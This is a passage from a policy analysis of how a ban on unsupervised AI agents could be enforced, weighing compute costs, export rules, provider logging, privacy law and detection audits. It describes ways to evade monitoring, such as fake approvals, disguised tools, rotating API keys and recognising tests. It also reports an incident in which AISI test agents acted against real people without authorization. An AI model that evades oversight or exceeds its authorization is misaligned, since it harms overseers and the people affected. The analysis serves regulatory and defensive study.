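A ban on only the most capable systems would gain some time because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but how much time depends on how the law defines "most capable". Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, reached the score of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at the start of September. If a law had covered every system at or above that score, it would have applied only to closed models for the next 64 days. After that, anyone with enough processors could have run a covered system without an inference provider.

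Legislators could instead raise the threshold each time the best closed models improve. Open-weight models would then rarely be covered, and a few large companies could do most of the enforcement. But the law would also stop covering abilities that had seemed dangerous enough to restrict a few months earlier, even though being easier to get would not make them less dangerous.

### What it costs to run a strong open model

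Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, a common way to shrink a model, they take up:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.4 terabytes

The processors must hold all of that in memory, with room left for the requests they are working on. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a standard server with eight of them has 640. The traders would need three such servers, or one server with eight of the newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each.

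In mid-October the going rate for an H100 was $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Late in November a B300 cost $10.85, according to its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That gives:

24 H100 chips × $2.74 = $65.76 an hour, or about $1,580 a day

8 B300 chips × $10.85 = $86.80 an hour, or about $2,080 a day

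Some sellers charge much less. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 providers, has listed B300 chips from $3.51, though the cheapest offers may let the seller interrupt the work.

Buying the same answers through an API is far cheaper for one agent. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At 2,600 input and 400 output tokens per request, the traders' 1,152 daily requests would cost about $10.60 a day. Renting even the H100 servers would cost them about 150 times as much. Renting would make sense only if about 150 similar agents shared the machines, or if the traders cared a great deal about leaving no log.

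Smaller models can run on cheaper hardware, but they are less capable. In September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on one index. On the same index, Mozilla found that the best model able to run on one server was ten points below the top score, and the best on a single processor was 23 below. Renting one H100 costs about $66 a day. GPUTable has listed the RTX 4090, a gaming card that can hold a model of roughly 30 billion parameters at 4 bits, from 6 cents an hour, or $1.44 a day. An operator who can accept a weaker model can therefore avoid request logs for less than an API would cost.

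### The November rule on remote access

The United States already restricts some rentals of advanced chips, though for years it did not. In 2009 the Commerce Department concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

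The rule in force since November 19, 2026, narrows that gap. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a license to export, re-export or transfer chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to a covered customer. Covered customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China and Hong Kong.

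In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely true, so an exporter can't escape the rule by refusing to look at obvious evidence. But the rule does not presume that an exporter knows every customer of every data center, and an exporter could easily miss a single small renter in good faith.

The threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance applies to a single data center or to several that are networked to share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without that provision, a company could have avoided the threshold by splitting its chips between neighboring sites. The rule also applies when a data center changes its use, for example by taking on a covered customer after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get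 a license. The public can comment on the rule until January 19.

The rule depends on where the customer's company is based and how much computing power it gets, not on how autonomous the AI is. A Chinese film studio could need a license to render cartoons. The four traders are not based in a listed country, so they could run an unsupervised agent on any number of chips without one.

### How low a threshold would have to go

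The rule's unit of processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Renting 760 H100 chips would cost about $50,000 a day. The machines that could run one agent are far below the threshold:

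| Equipment | Units | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100 chips | 12,000,000 | 100% |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers, enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 379,000 | 3.2% |
| One eight-chip H100 server | 126,000 | 1.1% |
| One H100 | 15,800 | 0.13% |
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | 5,300 | 0.04% |

Earlier American thresholds were also much too high for this purpose. According to JD Supra, a January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, required exporters using one of its exceptions to notify the government of shipments totaling 3.2 million units of processing performance or more, equivalent to about 25 eight-chip servers.

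A government would have to lower the threshold to about 1 percent of its present level to cover an agent running on one server, and to 1/760 of its present level to cover an agent running on one H100. At the H100 level, the rule would apply to almost everyone who rents a data-center processor, including university laboratories, animation studios and startups training small models. A threshold low enough to cover the gaming card would also cover computers that many teenagers own.

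Lowering the threshold would not separate lawful renters from unlawful ones, because an agent breaks the autonomy ban by running unsupervised, which it can do on one chip. Counting chips across linked data centers would not help either, since a person with four agents could rent one chip from each of four unrelated companies.

### Duties on hosts and checks on rentals

The easiest remedy is to give commercial hosts the same duties as other inference providers. Hosts already count tokens for billing, and they can recognize an order-placing tool as well as OpenAI can. The law would need to cover any company that runs a model for others, whoever developed it. A law that regulated developers, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, could miss a host that has never trained a model.

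Some customers would respond by renting processors and running a model themselves. Running the full Kimi K3.1 Pro for a single agent this way costs about 150 times as much as using a host, which should keep most customers who need that model with a host. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, 27 percent of respondents named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, and 23 percent named the complexity of deploying and scaling them. But an operator satisfied with a small model would pay much less. Other customers might buy from a foreign host, including Moonshot itself, which would have little reason to answer questions from an American regulator.

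A government could also require identity checks for all rentals, with no threshold. EconoTimes' October price sample alone included 34 providers, and GPUTable's list includes Vast.ai, a marketplace where many small owners rent out their machines. Suppose 500,000 customers rent processors and 200 of them run prohibited agents. At the $17 per check assumed earlier for wrapper companies, checking everyone would cost:

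500,000 × $17 = $8.5 million

That is $42,500 for each of the 200 prohibited operators, and the provider would still not know which customers they were. An inference provider can search its request logs after an identity check, but a compute provider has no such logs.

The checks would be more useful after something had gone wrong. If an unsupervised agent sent threatening emails or broke into a company's computers, the victim's records might contain the rented machine's network address. The compute provider could match the address and time to a customer. To do this, it would need a verified name, a payment record and a list of which customer used which machine when. Keeping these records would seldom prevent a violation, but it is a reasonable minimum to ask of every compute provider because it involves no inspection of anyone's work.

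### Monitoring inside secure hardware

Some advanced chips, including the H100, can encrypt a customer's work so that the owner of the machine can't read it. These chips can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software they have loaded. Customers use these features to protect confidential data from the compute provider, which leaves the provider with even less evidence than usual of what the customer is running.

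A regulator could put the same features to a different use:

1. It approves versions of the software that runs models, each containing a small monitoring program.
2. When a rented machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The compute provider compares the fingerprint with the approved list and disconnects the machine if there is no match.
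4. The monitoring program counts tool calls and the hours since a person last approved anything, and alerts the provider only when the agent passes the legal limit.

In principle, this would let the provider tell whether a model is acting autonomously without seeing the text. It would be better than either a full request log or a record of processor load.

The practical problems are severe. An operator could fool the monitoring program with automatic approvals, or with orders written as plain text instead of tool calls. People who run open-weight models also modify the software constantly, and changing one line produces a new fingerprint that is not on the list. The biggest problem is that a renter could claim to be doing something else, such as rendering a film. To prevent this, the provider would have to refuse all unapproved software, so anyone renting an advanced chip could run only programs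 that the government had accepted. Older chips and most gaming cards can't produce these attestations.

Ansari argues that hardware controls can cover about as much as inference controls only under particular conditions, and cites Gomes's warning that restricting open-weight models without also governing hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere. The warning is sound, but hardware monitoring would suit a few large data centers much better than thousands of individually rented chips. Such monitoring might be worth developing to enforce a ban on the most capable systems, which need more processors.

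### Limits on publishing weights

A government could try to prevent the problem by forbidding developers to publish powerful models, but it would have to give up many of the benefits of open models. Mozilla, which advocates open models, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model together with its data and training code. In Mozilla's survey, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones.

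Open weights also protect privacy better than any provider's promise can. A hospital that runs a published model on its own machines can summarize patients' records without sending them to an AI company, so no provider has a log that someone could read, leak, or demand in a lawsuit. The traders would benefit from the same lack of records, and a rule ending that for them would also end it for the hospital.

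A limit might preserve most of these uses if it applied only to the largest new models, since a speech model or a plant-disease model would be far too small to be covered. But it would not affect existing copies. Kimi K3.1 Pro has been available for a month, and deleting it from Hugging Face would leave it on the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

A limit on publishing weights would also do little if only one country adopted it. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If only the United States banned publication, Americans would lose models like Amazon's Ergo but could still download a better one from Moonshot. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Commerce Department had already said it would not enforce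 a 2025 export control on certain model weights, and the November rule also formally removed that control.

Developers can weaken some dangerous skills in the models they publish. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing it, and the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5 to 81.0 percent. That is a modest reduction in a fairly specific skill. Autonomy would be harder to remove, because the abilities an agent uses to act alone, such as planning several steps and calling tools, also make it useful under supervision.

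If the United States and China agreed to delay publication of the most capable models by, say, a year, closed providers would have more time to detect misuse and others more time to prepare. The delay would have to apply before each release, and both governments would have to enforce it against companies that gain customers by publishing early. It would not affect the traders, who could keep using the model they already have.

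## The privacy cost for all users

To find the few customers who run unsupervised agents, a provider has to search everyone else's records too. If 1,000 of its 10 million accounts run prohibited agents, as in the earlier example, it has to search 9,999 other accounts for each one that does. More than a billion people now use AI, most of them through an account with a provider, though a hospital can stay out of a provider's logs by running a published model on its own machines.

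### Compared with a cap on training

A cap on training compute would affect far fewer people. Heim and colleagues limited their plan to customers whose computing jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Allison and Triolo noted that US officials could defend the 2024 Commerce draft by arguing that it would at first apply to only a handful of foreign companies.

| | Cap on training compute | Logging to find autonomous agents |
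|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that can afford very large training runs | Everyone who sends a request to a provider's model |
| What the provider records | Processor hours, dates and the customer's name | Times, tools and perhaps the text of every request |
| Whose secrets a leak would expose | A few companies' | Customers', and those of the people they write about |
| What it misses | Agents built on existing models | Agents on the operator's own hardware |

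The cap is much better for privacy. Inspectors might learn a developer's trade secrets, but they would have no reason to read anyone's conversations. The cap can't replace a search for agents that use existing models, but a legislature that mainly fears what future models could do unsupervised should consider a cap first.

### What people tell AI models

In a talk reported in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, noted that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. An agent connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords.

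In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Stanford researchers studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026). In more than half, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo, most often when they wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money.

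Personal details also appear in seemingly routine office work. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying information in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some of this information is about people who never agreed to a provider's terms, such as a patient whose letter a clinic wants translated.

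Attaching a verified name makes such a log far more dangerous, because a thief who steals conversations with names attached can contact everyone who wrote about a debt or an affair. Without the names, the thief would have to work out who wrote each conversation, and a list of verified customers alone would show only who uses AI. In 2020 a hacker used records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, to blackmail its patients. The breach affected about 33,000 patients, and the hacker emailed patients individually to demand €200 in bitcoin from each to keep their therapy notes private.

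### Stolen identity documents

Checking identities creates a second collection of data worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers who attacked one of its customer-support contractors might have obtained photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent to prove their age. Tea, a dating-safety app, lost about 13,000 selfies and identity photos the same year. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, a company that verifies identities for other businesses, had been available online for more than a year.

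Anthropic leaves customers' identity documents and selfies with Persona, so a thief who broke into Anthropic's conversation logs would not automatically get them. But some Anthropic staff can open Persona's records, so one employee's stolen login might expose both the conversations and the identity records.

An autonomy law should let providers delete the images as soon as a check succeeds and keep only the name, document type and date. Providers could then no longer re-examine a document they later suspected was false. That loss is small compared with the danger of keeping millions of passport photos, especially since a thief would still have pictures of customers' faces after the customers replaced their passports.

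### Court orders

A court can override a provider's promise to delete records. On May 13, 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI quoted the order in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). The order applied to consumer ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, and it covered conversations that users had deleted.

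The general duty ended on September 26, 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), but the company was still holding some data from April to September. Willison (2025) reported that OpenAI also had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

The publishers wanted to read conversations as well as have them preserved. They asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed handing over only those that matched certain search terms. The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the full 20 million, and a district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

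According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025), OpenAI had argued that 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations, all but about 2,000, had nothing to do with the case. But the district judge accepted that even unrelated conversations could matter to OpenAI's defense, and found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to protect users. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

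In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI warned that anyone suing an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations. OpenAI had its own reasons to resist, since publishers were suing it over copyright, but those publishers had no interest in most of the people whose conversations they received. Logs kept only to detect autonomous agents could attract similar demands, perhaps from a customer's divorce lawyer or former business partner. A law that requires such logs should forbid their use in unrelated lawsuits.

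Ordinary consumers had the least protection. The preservation order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no text to preserve. None of the 20 million conversations came from business or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

### Police requests and new uses

Governments are asking OpenAI for user data much more often. Its figures for late 2024, late 2025 and early 2026 are:

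| Period | Requests for account and other non-content data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total number of requests rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months. Some of the increase reflects ChatGPT's growth, and 794 is still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic received only 22 requests for user data in the second half of 2025, and seven requests to preserve it.

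Most requests start with a known suspect, but police can also start with a prompt and ask who typed it. Abdalla calls this a reverse search and describes an American case in which a ChatGPT user told an undercover officer about specific prompts, and the government then asked OpenAI to identify the user. The request was narrow and helped solve a serious child-safety case. A different government could use the same method to find everyone who asked how to organize a protest, and if their accounts were verified, it would also get their legal names.

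Companies and governments also find new uses for data they already have. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target advertisements, and paid a $150 million penalty in 2022. Singapore's government said it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace COVID-19 contacts, but disclosed in January 2021 that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. AI companies face similar questions. *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票* (Wang, 2026) reported that in June 2026 New York's attorney general demanded documents about OpenAI's advertising and its handling of personal and health data.

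Enforcing the autonomy ban would also require strangers to read private text. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over outside companies reviewing millions of conversations. In the earlier example, each search wrongly flagged 20,800 accounts. If a provider searched every month and flagged different accounts each time, reviewers would examine about 250,000 innocent accounts a year. Registering most lawful agents would cut that to about 34,000.

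### Self-censorship

Some people avoid sensitive subjects when they think someone is watching. For *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Monthly views had risen to about 3 million when newspapers published Edward Snowden's revelations about US mass surveillance in June 2013, and they fell to about 2.2 million within two months. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have inflated the earlier figure, so the revelations might not explain the whole drop.

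The economist Catherine Tucker and the privacy campaigner Alex Marthews studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries around the same date. Searches for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell relative to the others, but by only a few percent.

An experiment can better isolate the cause. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants about government surveillance, then asked all of them how willing they would be to comment on a made-up Facebook post about US airstrikes. Among those who thought the government was monitoring them, people who believed their opinion was unpopular were less willing to comment. The study did not measure whether people actually commented.

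The closest precedent for compulsory logging is a German law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. In 2008, when the law was new, the polling company Forsa surveyed about 1,000 people about it. Fifty-two percent said they would probably not use phone or email to contact a drug counselor, psychotherapist or marriage counselor because of the law, and 11 percent said they had already avoided phone or email on some occasion. Opponents of the law commissioned the survey, but its results matter here because the law covered only metadata, not the content of communications.

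None of these studies tested AI users, who might mind a search for trading agents less than government spying. But a law that keeps 5 percent of people from asking about an illness or an abusive partner would do more harm than most unattended agents do.

### People without accepted documents

The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. In the United States, University of Maryland researchers estimated in 2024 that about 2.6 million adult citizens had no government photo ID. Others have documents that a provider won't accept. For example, Anthropic refuses temporary paper IDs, so someone without a passport who is waiting for a replacement driver's license could fail the check.

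A universal identity check would deny these people AI altogether. If the provider checked only customers whose software can act on outside systems, people who can't pass the check could still use a chatbot but not an agent that books travel or pays bills. Providers should offer them another way to verify their identity, such as an appointment with a person who can consider other evidence.

### European law on compulsory records

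The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, personal data and free expression. A law that interferes with them must be necessary and proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this test to laws that made phone and internet companies record who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

| Ruling | What the Court decided | What it suggests for request logs |
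|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Struck down an EU directive requiring six months to two years of retention | Leaving out the content does not make a universal log lawful |
| *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) | Rejected general retention even for fighting serious crime | An important purpose is not enough |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Allowed general retention for a limited time under a serious, genuine threat to national security, and targeted retention for serious crime | A law could cover selected accounts if it chose them by objective criteria |
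| *SpaceNet* (2022) | Rejected German periods of four and ten weeks | Short retention does not rescue a universal duty |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | Allowed general retention of IP addresses for pursuing ordinary offenses, if companies keep them strictly apart from more revealing data | Identity files have a better chance if they are separate from request logs |

The 2020 ruling also applied the Charter, through general data protection law, to companies that host online content, and it rejected general retention there too. A court would probably treat AI providers similarly, even though they are not phone companies, because their logs can reveal more than a list of phone calls.

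A duty to log every user's requests would probably be unlawful in the EU, even if it covered only metadata, because autonomous trading is not a serious threat to national security and most users have no connection with it. A duty to search the logs would face a further obstacle, because in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's communications data only under a serious threat to national security.

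A narrower law might survive if it required logs only for accounts whose software can act on outside systems, since those customers have a direct connection with the risk. Even that is uncertain, because the Court has allowed targeted retention of traffic data only for serious crime and national security, and running an unattended agent may not count as either. The law would be easier to defend if it covered only business accounts.

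### American law on records held by companies

American courts are more tolerant of compulsory records. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions. Two years later it held that customers had no constitutional protection when the government obtained those records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it applied the same reasoning to dialed phone numbers. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others, a rule lawyers call the third-party doctrine.

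The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In 2018 it held that police conduct a search when they obtain long records of a phone's location from a phone company, so they generally need a warrant. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, it extended that protection to records covering short periods and to location records that users had chosen to let Google keep. Police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 meters of the bank.

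The vote was 6–3. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the robber had voluntarily given Google the information. The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether this search was lawful (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court rules constitutional privacy protections apply to cellphone users location history*).

The Court has not ruled on AI conversations, but the official summary of *Chatrie* compares location records to emails and documents that people store with Google and reasonably consider their own. A chatbot conversation is much more like an email than a dialed number. The digital-rights group EFF reads the decision as protecting records that phone apps generate. Police would therefore probably need a warrant for the text of requests. Request times and token counts are closer to dialed numbers, so they may have less protection.

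These cases limit what information the government may obtain, but not what it may require companies to keep. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object to a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers. U.S. courts would therefore probably uphold a general duty to log metadata but strike down a duty to hand over text without a warrant.

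It is harder to predict how courts would rule on a compulsory search of the text. They might treat the provider as the government's agent, and *Chatrie* makes it easier for users to argue that they have a privacy interest in what the provider reads. A universal identity check could also face a free-speech challenge, since people have some right to read and write anonymously. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography websites in 2025, but it relied on the need to protect children, which would not justify identifying every adult who uses a chatbot.

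None of this would stop orders like the one the Times won. The Fourth Amendment, which requires warrants for many searches, restrains the government but not private litigants.

### Keeping less

A provider could keep only metadata, which would remove the most personal material, but metadata can still reveal a lot. In a 2016 study, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell collected phone records without any content from 823 volunteers and correctly inferred that one had an irregular heartbeat and another owned a particular type of rifle. A tool name in a request log, such as `check_blood_sugar`, could be just as revealing. Without the text, the provider also could not tell a trading simulator from a real account.

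Deleting records sooner would limit how much a thief could take. If an account is equally active throughout, a 30-day log holds a sixth as much as a 180-day log. But the provider would lose evidence of problems that take months to surface, such as Anthropic's false police tip, and would have less past activity to compare a suspicious account against.

A provider could also match its searches to the risk by searching only the logs of customers who meet the tool-based trigger for identity checks, leaving out those who only chat. In the example with 10 million accounts, the search would then cover at most the roughly 2 million that run agents, and would avoid about 800 false flags on the others. But it would miss operators who disguise their tools.

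### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model describes each conversation briefly, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers.
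3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

Clio reconstructed the categories of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94 percent accuracy. An audit using 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a billion would cost about $490,000 at the same rate.

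Clio's privacy rules would hide the four traders. Their agent sends 1,152 similar requests a day, enough to form a group, but Clio would discard the group because all the requests come from one account. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior.

For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. This version helped Anthropic catch spam networks and people reselling access to Claude. It could help enforce an autonomy ban, but lawmakers should not assume it protects privacy as well as the research version does.

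Even the research version may leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations as targets. They added conversations of their own and, knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, recovered that person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. The attack worked less often when Clio analyzed more conversations at once.

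Anthropic questioned how practical the attack would be, and Imperial College London audited data from the company's 2026 research program without identifying any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who could both add conversations and read the published results. Their objection is reasonable, but they tested a copy of Anthropic's system, not the live one, so the real risk is unclear.

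### Analysis inside secure hardware

The monitoring program proposed for rented chips could also protect customers of an inference provider. The provider would run both the model and the search inside hardware its staff cannot read. The customer's software would check the chip's attestation, then encrypt each request so that only the approved program could read it. After the model answered, the program would delete the text, and it would alert the provider only if the account passed a set limit.

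Apple has used secure hardware for some AI requests since 2024, and Meta has designed a similar system for WhatsApp, although neither company did so to look for prohibited agents. This approach would leave very little text for courts to obtain or thieves to steal.

It would also leave reviewers with very little to read when deciding whether an alert was correct. If the provider learned of a new way to disguise agents, it could not search past requests for it. The hardware's protections can also be broken. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to secure systems extracted secret keys from them using less than $1,000 of equipment. A provider has physical access to its own servers, so outside inspectors would have to check the machines as well as the software.

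### Proving a fact without a name

Cryptography can let a customer prove that someone has verified their identity without telling the provider who they are. A bank or government office would check the person's documents once and put a signed credential on their phone. The phone could then prove to the provider, for example, that a trusted office had verified its owner. It would do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

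To keep a banned customer from simply opening another account, the phone could also compute a pseudonym from a secret stored with the credential:

pseudonym = *H*(secret, provider's name)

*H* is the same kind of function that wrapper companies would use for their customer codes. A person would always have the same pseudonym at a given provider, so a ban would last. Each provider would receive a different pseudonym for that person, so providers could not use the pseudonyms to combine their records.

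This would make some of the earlier enforcement steps harder. The provider would not know whom to call at 3 a.m. and could not warn competitors about a banned customer by name. Someone could also lend or sell a phone containing a valid credential. Attaching the person's name in encrypted form and giving the key to a court would partly address these problems. The court would reveal the name only after reviewing evidence of a violation. In the traders' case, that review might take days, so the provider would still need a working contact address.

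By the end of 2026, EU countries must offer digital identity wallets that let people prove selected facts, such as being over 18. Cryptographers have criticized the design because companies may be able to link repeated uses by the same person. Even so, a wallet check would be better than sending a passport photo to every AI company.

### What providers already hold

Defenders of provider monitoring reply that providers already have most of this information. Heim and colleagues make that point about compute providers, and it is largely true of inference providers too. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversation logs when the New York Times sought them in its lawsuit, and paying customers have usually given their provider a name and card number.

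Police can also identify many users without a formal identity check. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for non-content data, covering 307 accounts.

The reply is persuasive for metadata, since keeping the existing records for a year would add only a modest risk for most users. It is much weaker for text, because providers normally delete API requests after about 30 days and a six-month rule would put roughly six times as much text at risk. The rule would also end zero data retention, the only arrangement that kept conversations from being covered by the 2025 preservation order.

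The reply does not justify universal identity checks either, because a free user can now open an account with little more than an email address, which may not contain a real name. The reply also does not cover small hosts of open-weight models, some of which currently store much less than OpenAI and might have to build a large log for the first time.

For someone who only chats, the least intrusive workable scheme would add only a year of metadata retention. The traders would have to verify their identities and accept closer monitoring because they gave their software the power to spend money. To keep the scheme from expanding, the law should set both minimum and maximum retention periods and require providers to delete records when the maximum is reached.

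## Estimating what the scheme would catch

Whether this loss of privacy is worth accepting depends on how many unsupervised agents the scheme would find. No country has tried the scheme, so nobody has measured this. But a regulator could learn a good deal fairly cheaply by deliberately running unsupervised agents and recording who detects them.

### Planting test agents

The regulator would set up ordinary-looking companies, open accounts with providers, and run agents past the 24-hour limit in ways that hurt nobody, such as trading on a simulated exchange. It would then record which agents each provider found, how long that took, and what the provider did next.

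If a provider finds 80 of 100 planted agents, its true detection rate for agents of that kind probably lies between 71 and 87 percent. If it finds 16 of 20, the range is 58 to 92 percent, which is too wide to be much use.

The result also depends on how well the regulator hides its agents. Suppose a provider finds 90 of 100 agents with plainly named tools, but only 30 of 100 that restart every 12 hours under a new API key. If four-fifths of real violators are as careless as the first group and the rest hide as well as the second, the provider would find 78 percent of all violators. If only one-fifth are careless, it would find 42 percent. Nobody knows the real mix, so the regulator should publish the two results separately.

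A regulator could also publish how much work evasion takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, does this for the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two leading systems, released six months apart, whose safeguards took an expert 10 minutes to get around in one case and more than seven hours in the other. The regulator could report how many hours its staff needed to get an agent to run unnoticed for a month.

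Some of the planted agents should be lawful, with staff who answer the phone even at night. Otherwise a provider could get a perfect score by suspending every account. The accounts should also be months old and do some real work, because providers may learn to recognize a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test.

Planted agents can cause trouble outside the test. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations without authorization. AISI's *Incident Report* says it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. A regulator should give its agents narrow tools and working filters, and have a person watch them. This supervision technically makes the agents lawful, but the provider can't see it, so the test still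 works if nobody answers the provider's calls.

### Audits, missed cases and delay

Planted agents test only the disguises the regulator thought of. Auditors could look for other failures in the provider's records by checking that the provider ran the required search on every account, rerunning the search on a copy of the metadata, and reviewing a sample of the flags the provider dismissed.

To estimate how many real violations a provider misses, the regulator could borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. It needs two lists of violators made in different ways, perhaps one from the provider's search and one from cryptocurrency exchanges that noticed unattended trading. If *a* and *b* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of names on both, the estimated total is:

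*a* × *b* ÷ *m*

With 300 names on the provider's list, 100 on the exchanges' list and 30 on both, the estimate is 1,000 violators, of whom 630 are on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a violator more likely to be on the other. Careless operators would probably turn up on both, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The true number on neither list could be well above 630.

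The scheme's effect also depends on how quickly it catches an agent. If an agent would otherwise run for a year, stopping it after a week prevents 98 percent of its unsupervised time, and stopping it after 90 days prevents 75 percent. The regulator's reports on delay should include the planted agents that nobody found. Otherwise, a provider that finds the easy half in two days and never finds the rest would have a reported average delay of two days.

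### Why closed accounts prove little

Providers will find it easiest to report how many accounts they closed. If a provider closes 900 accounts, it may have caught 90 percent of 1,000 violators or 3 percent of 30,000. A higher number next year could mean better detection, more violations or more accounts closed by mistake. One customer can also be behind thousands of closed accounts. Anthropic traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies.

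Airport security shows how misleading such a count can be. In 2014 the US Transportation Security Administration found 2,212 guns in carry-on bags, then a record. Leaked results of undercover tests showed the next year that government testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

### Ratings of twenty controls

Without test results, the fullest estimate of how such controls would fare is a set of expert judgments by Ansari. For each of the twenty controls on inference, Ansari considered opponents with low, medium or high resources in four roles: the model's developer, whoever runs the model, its user, and someone who retrains it. That produced 240 ratings. The ones most relevant to an autonomy ban are:

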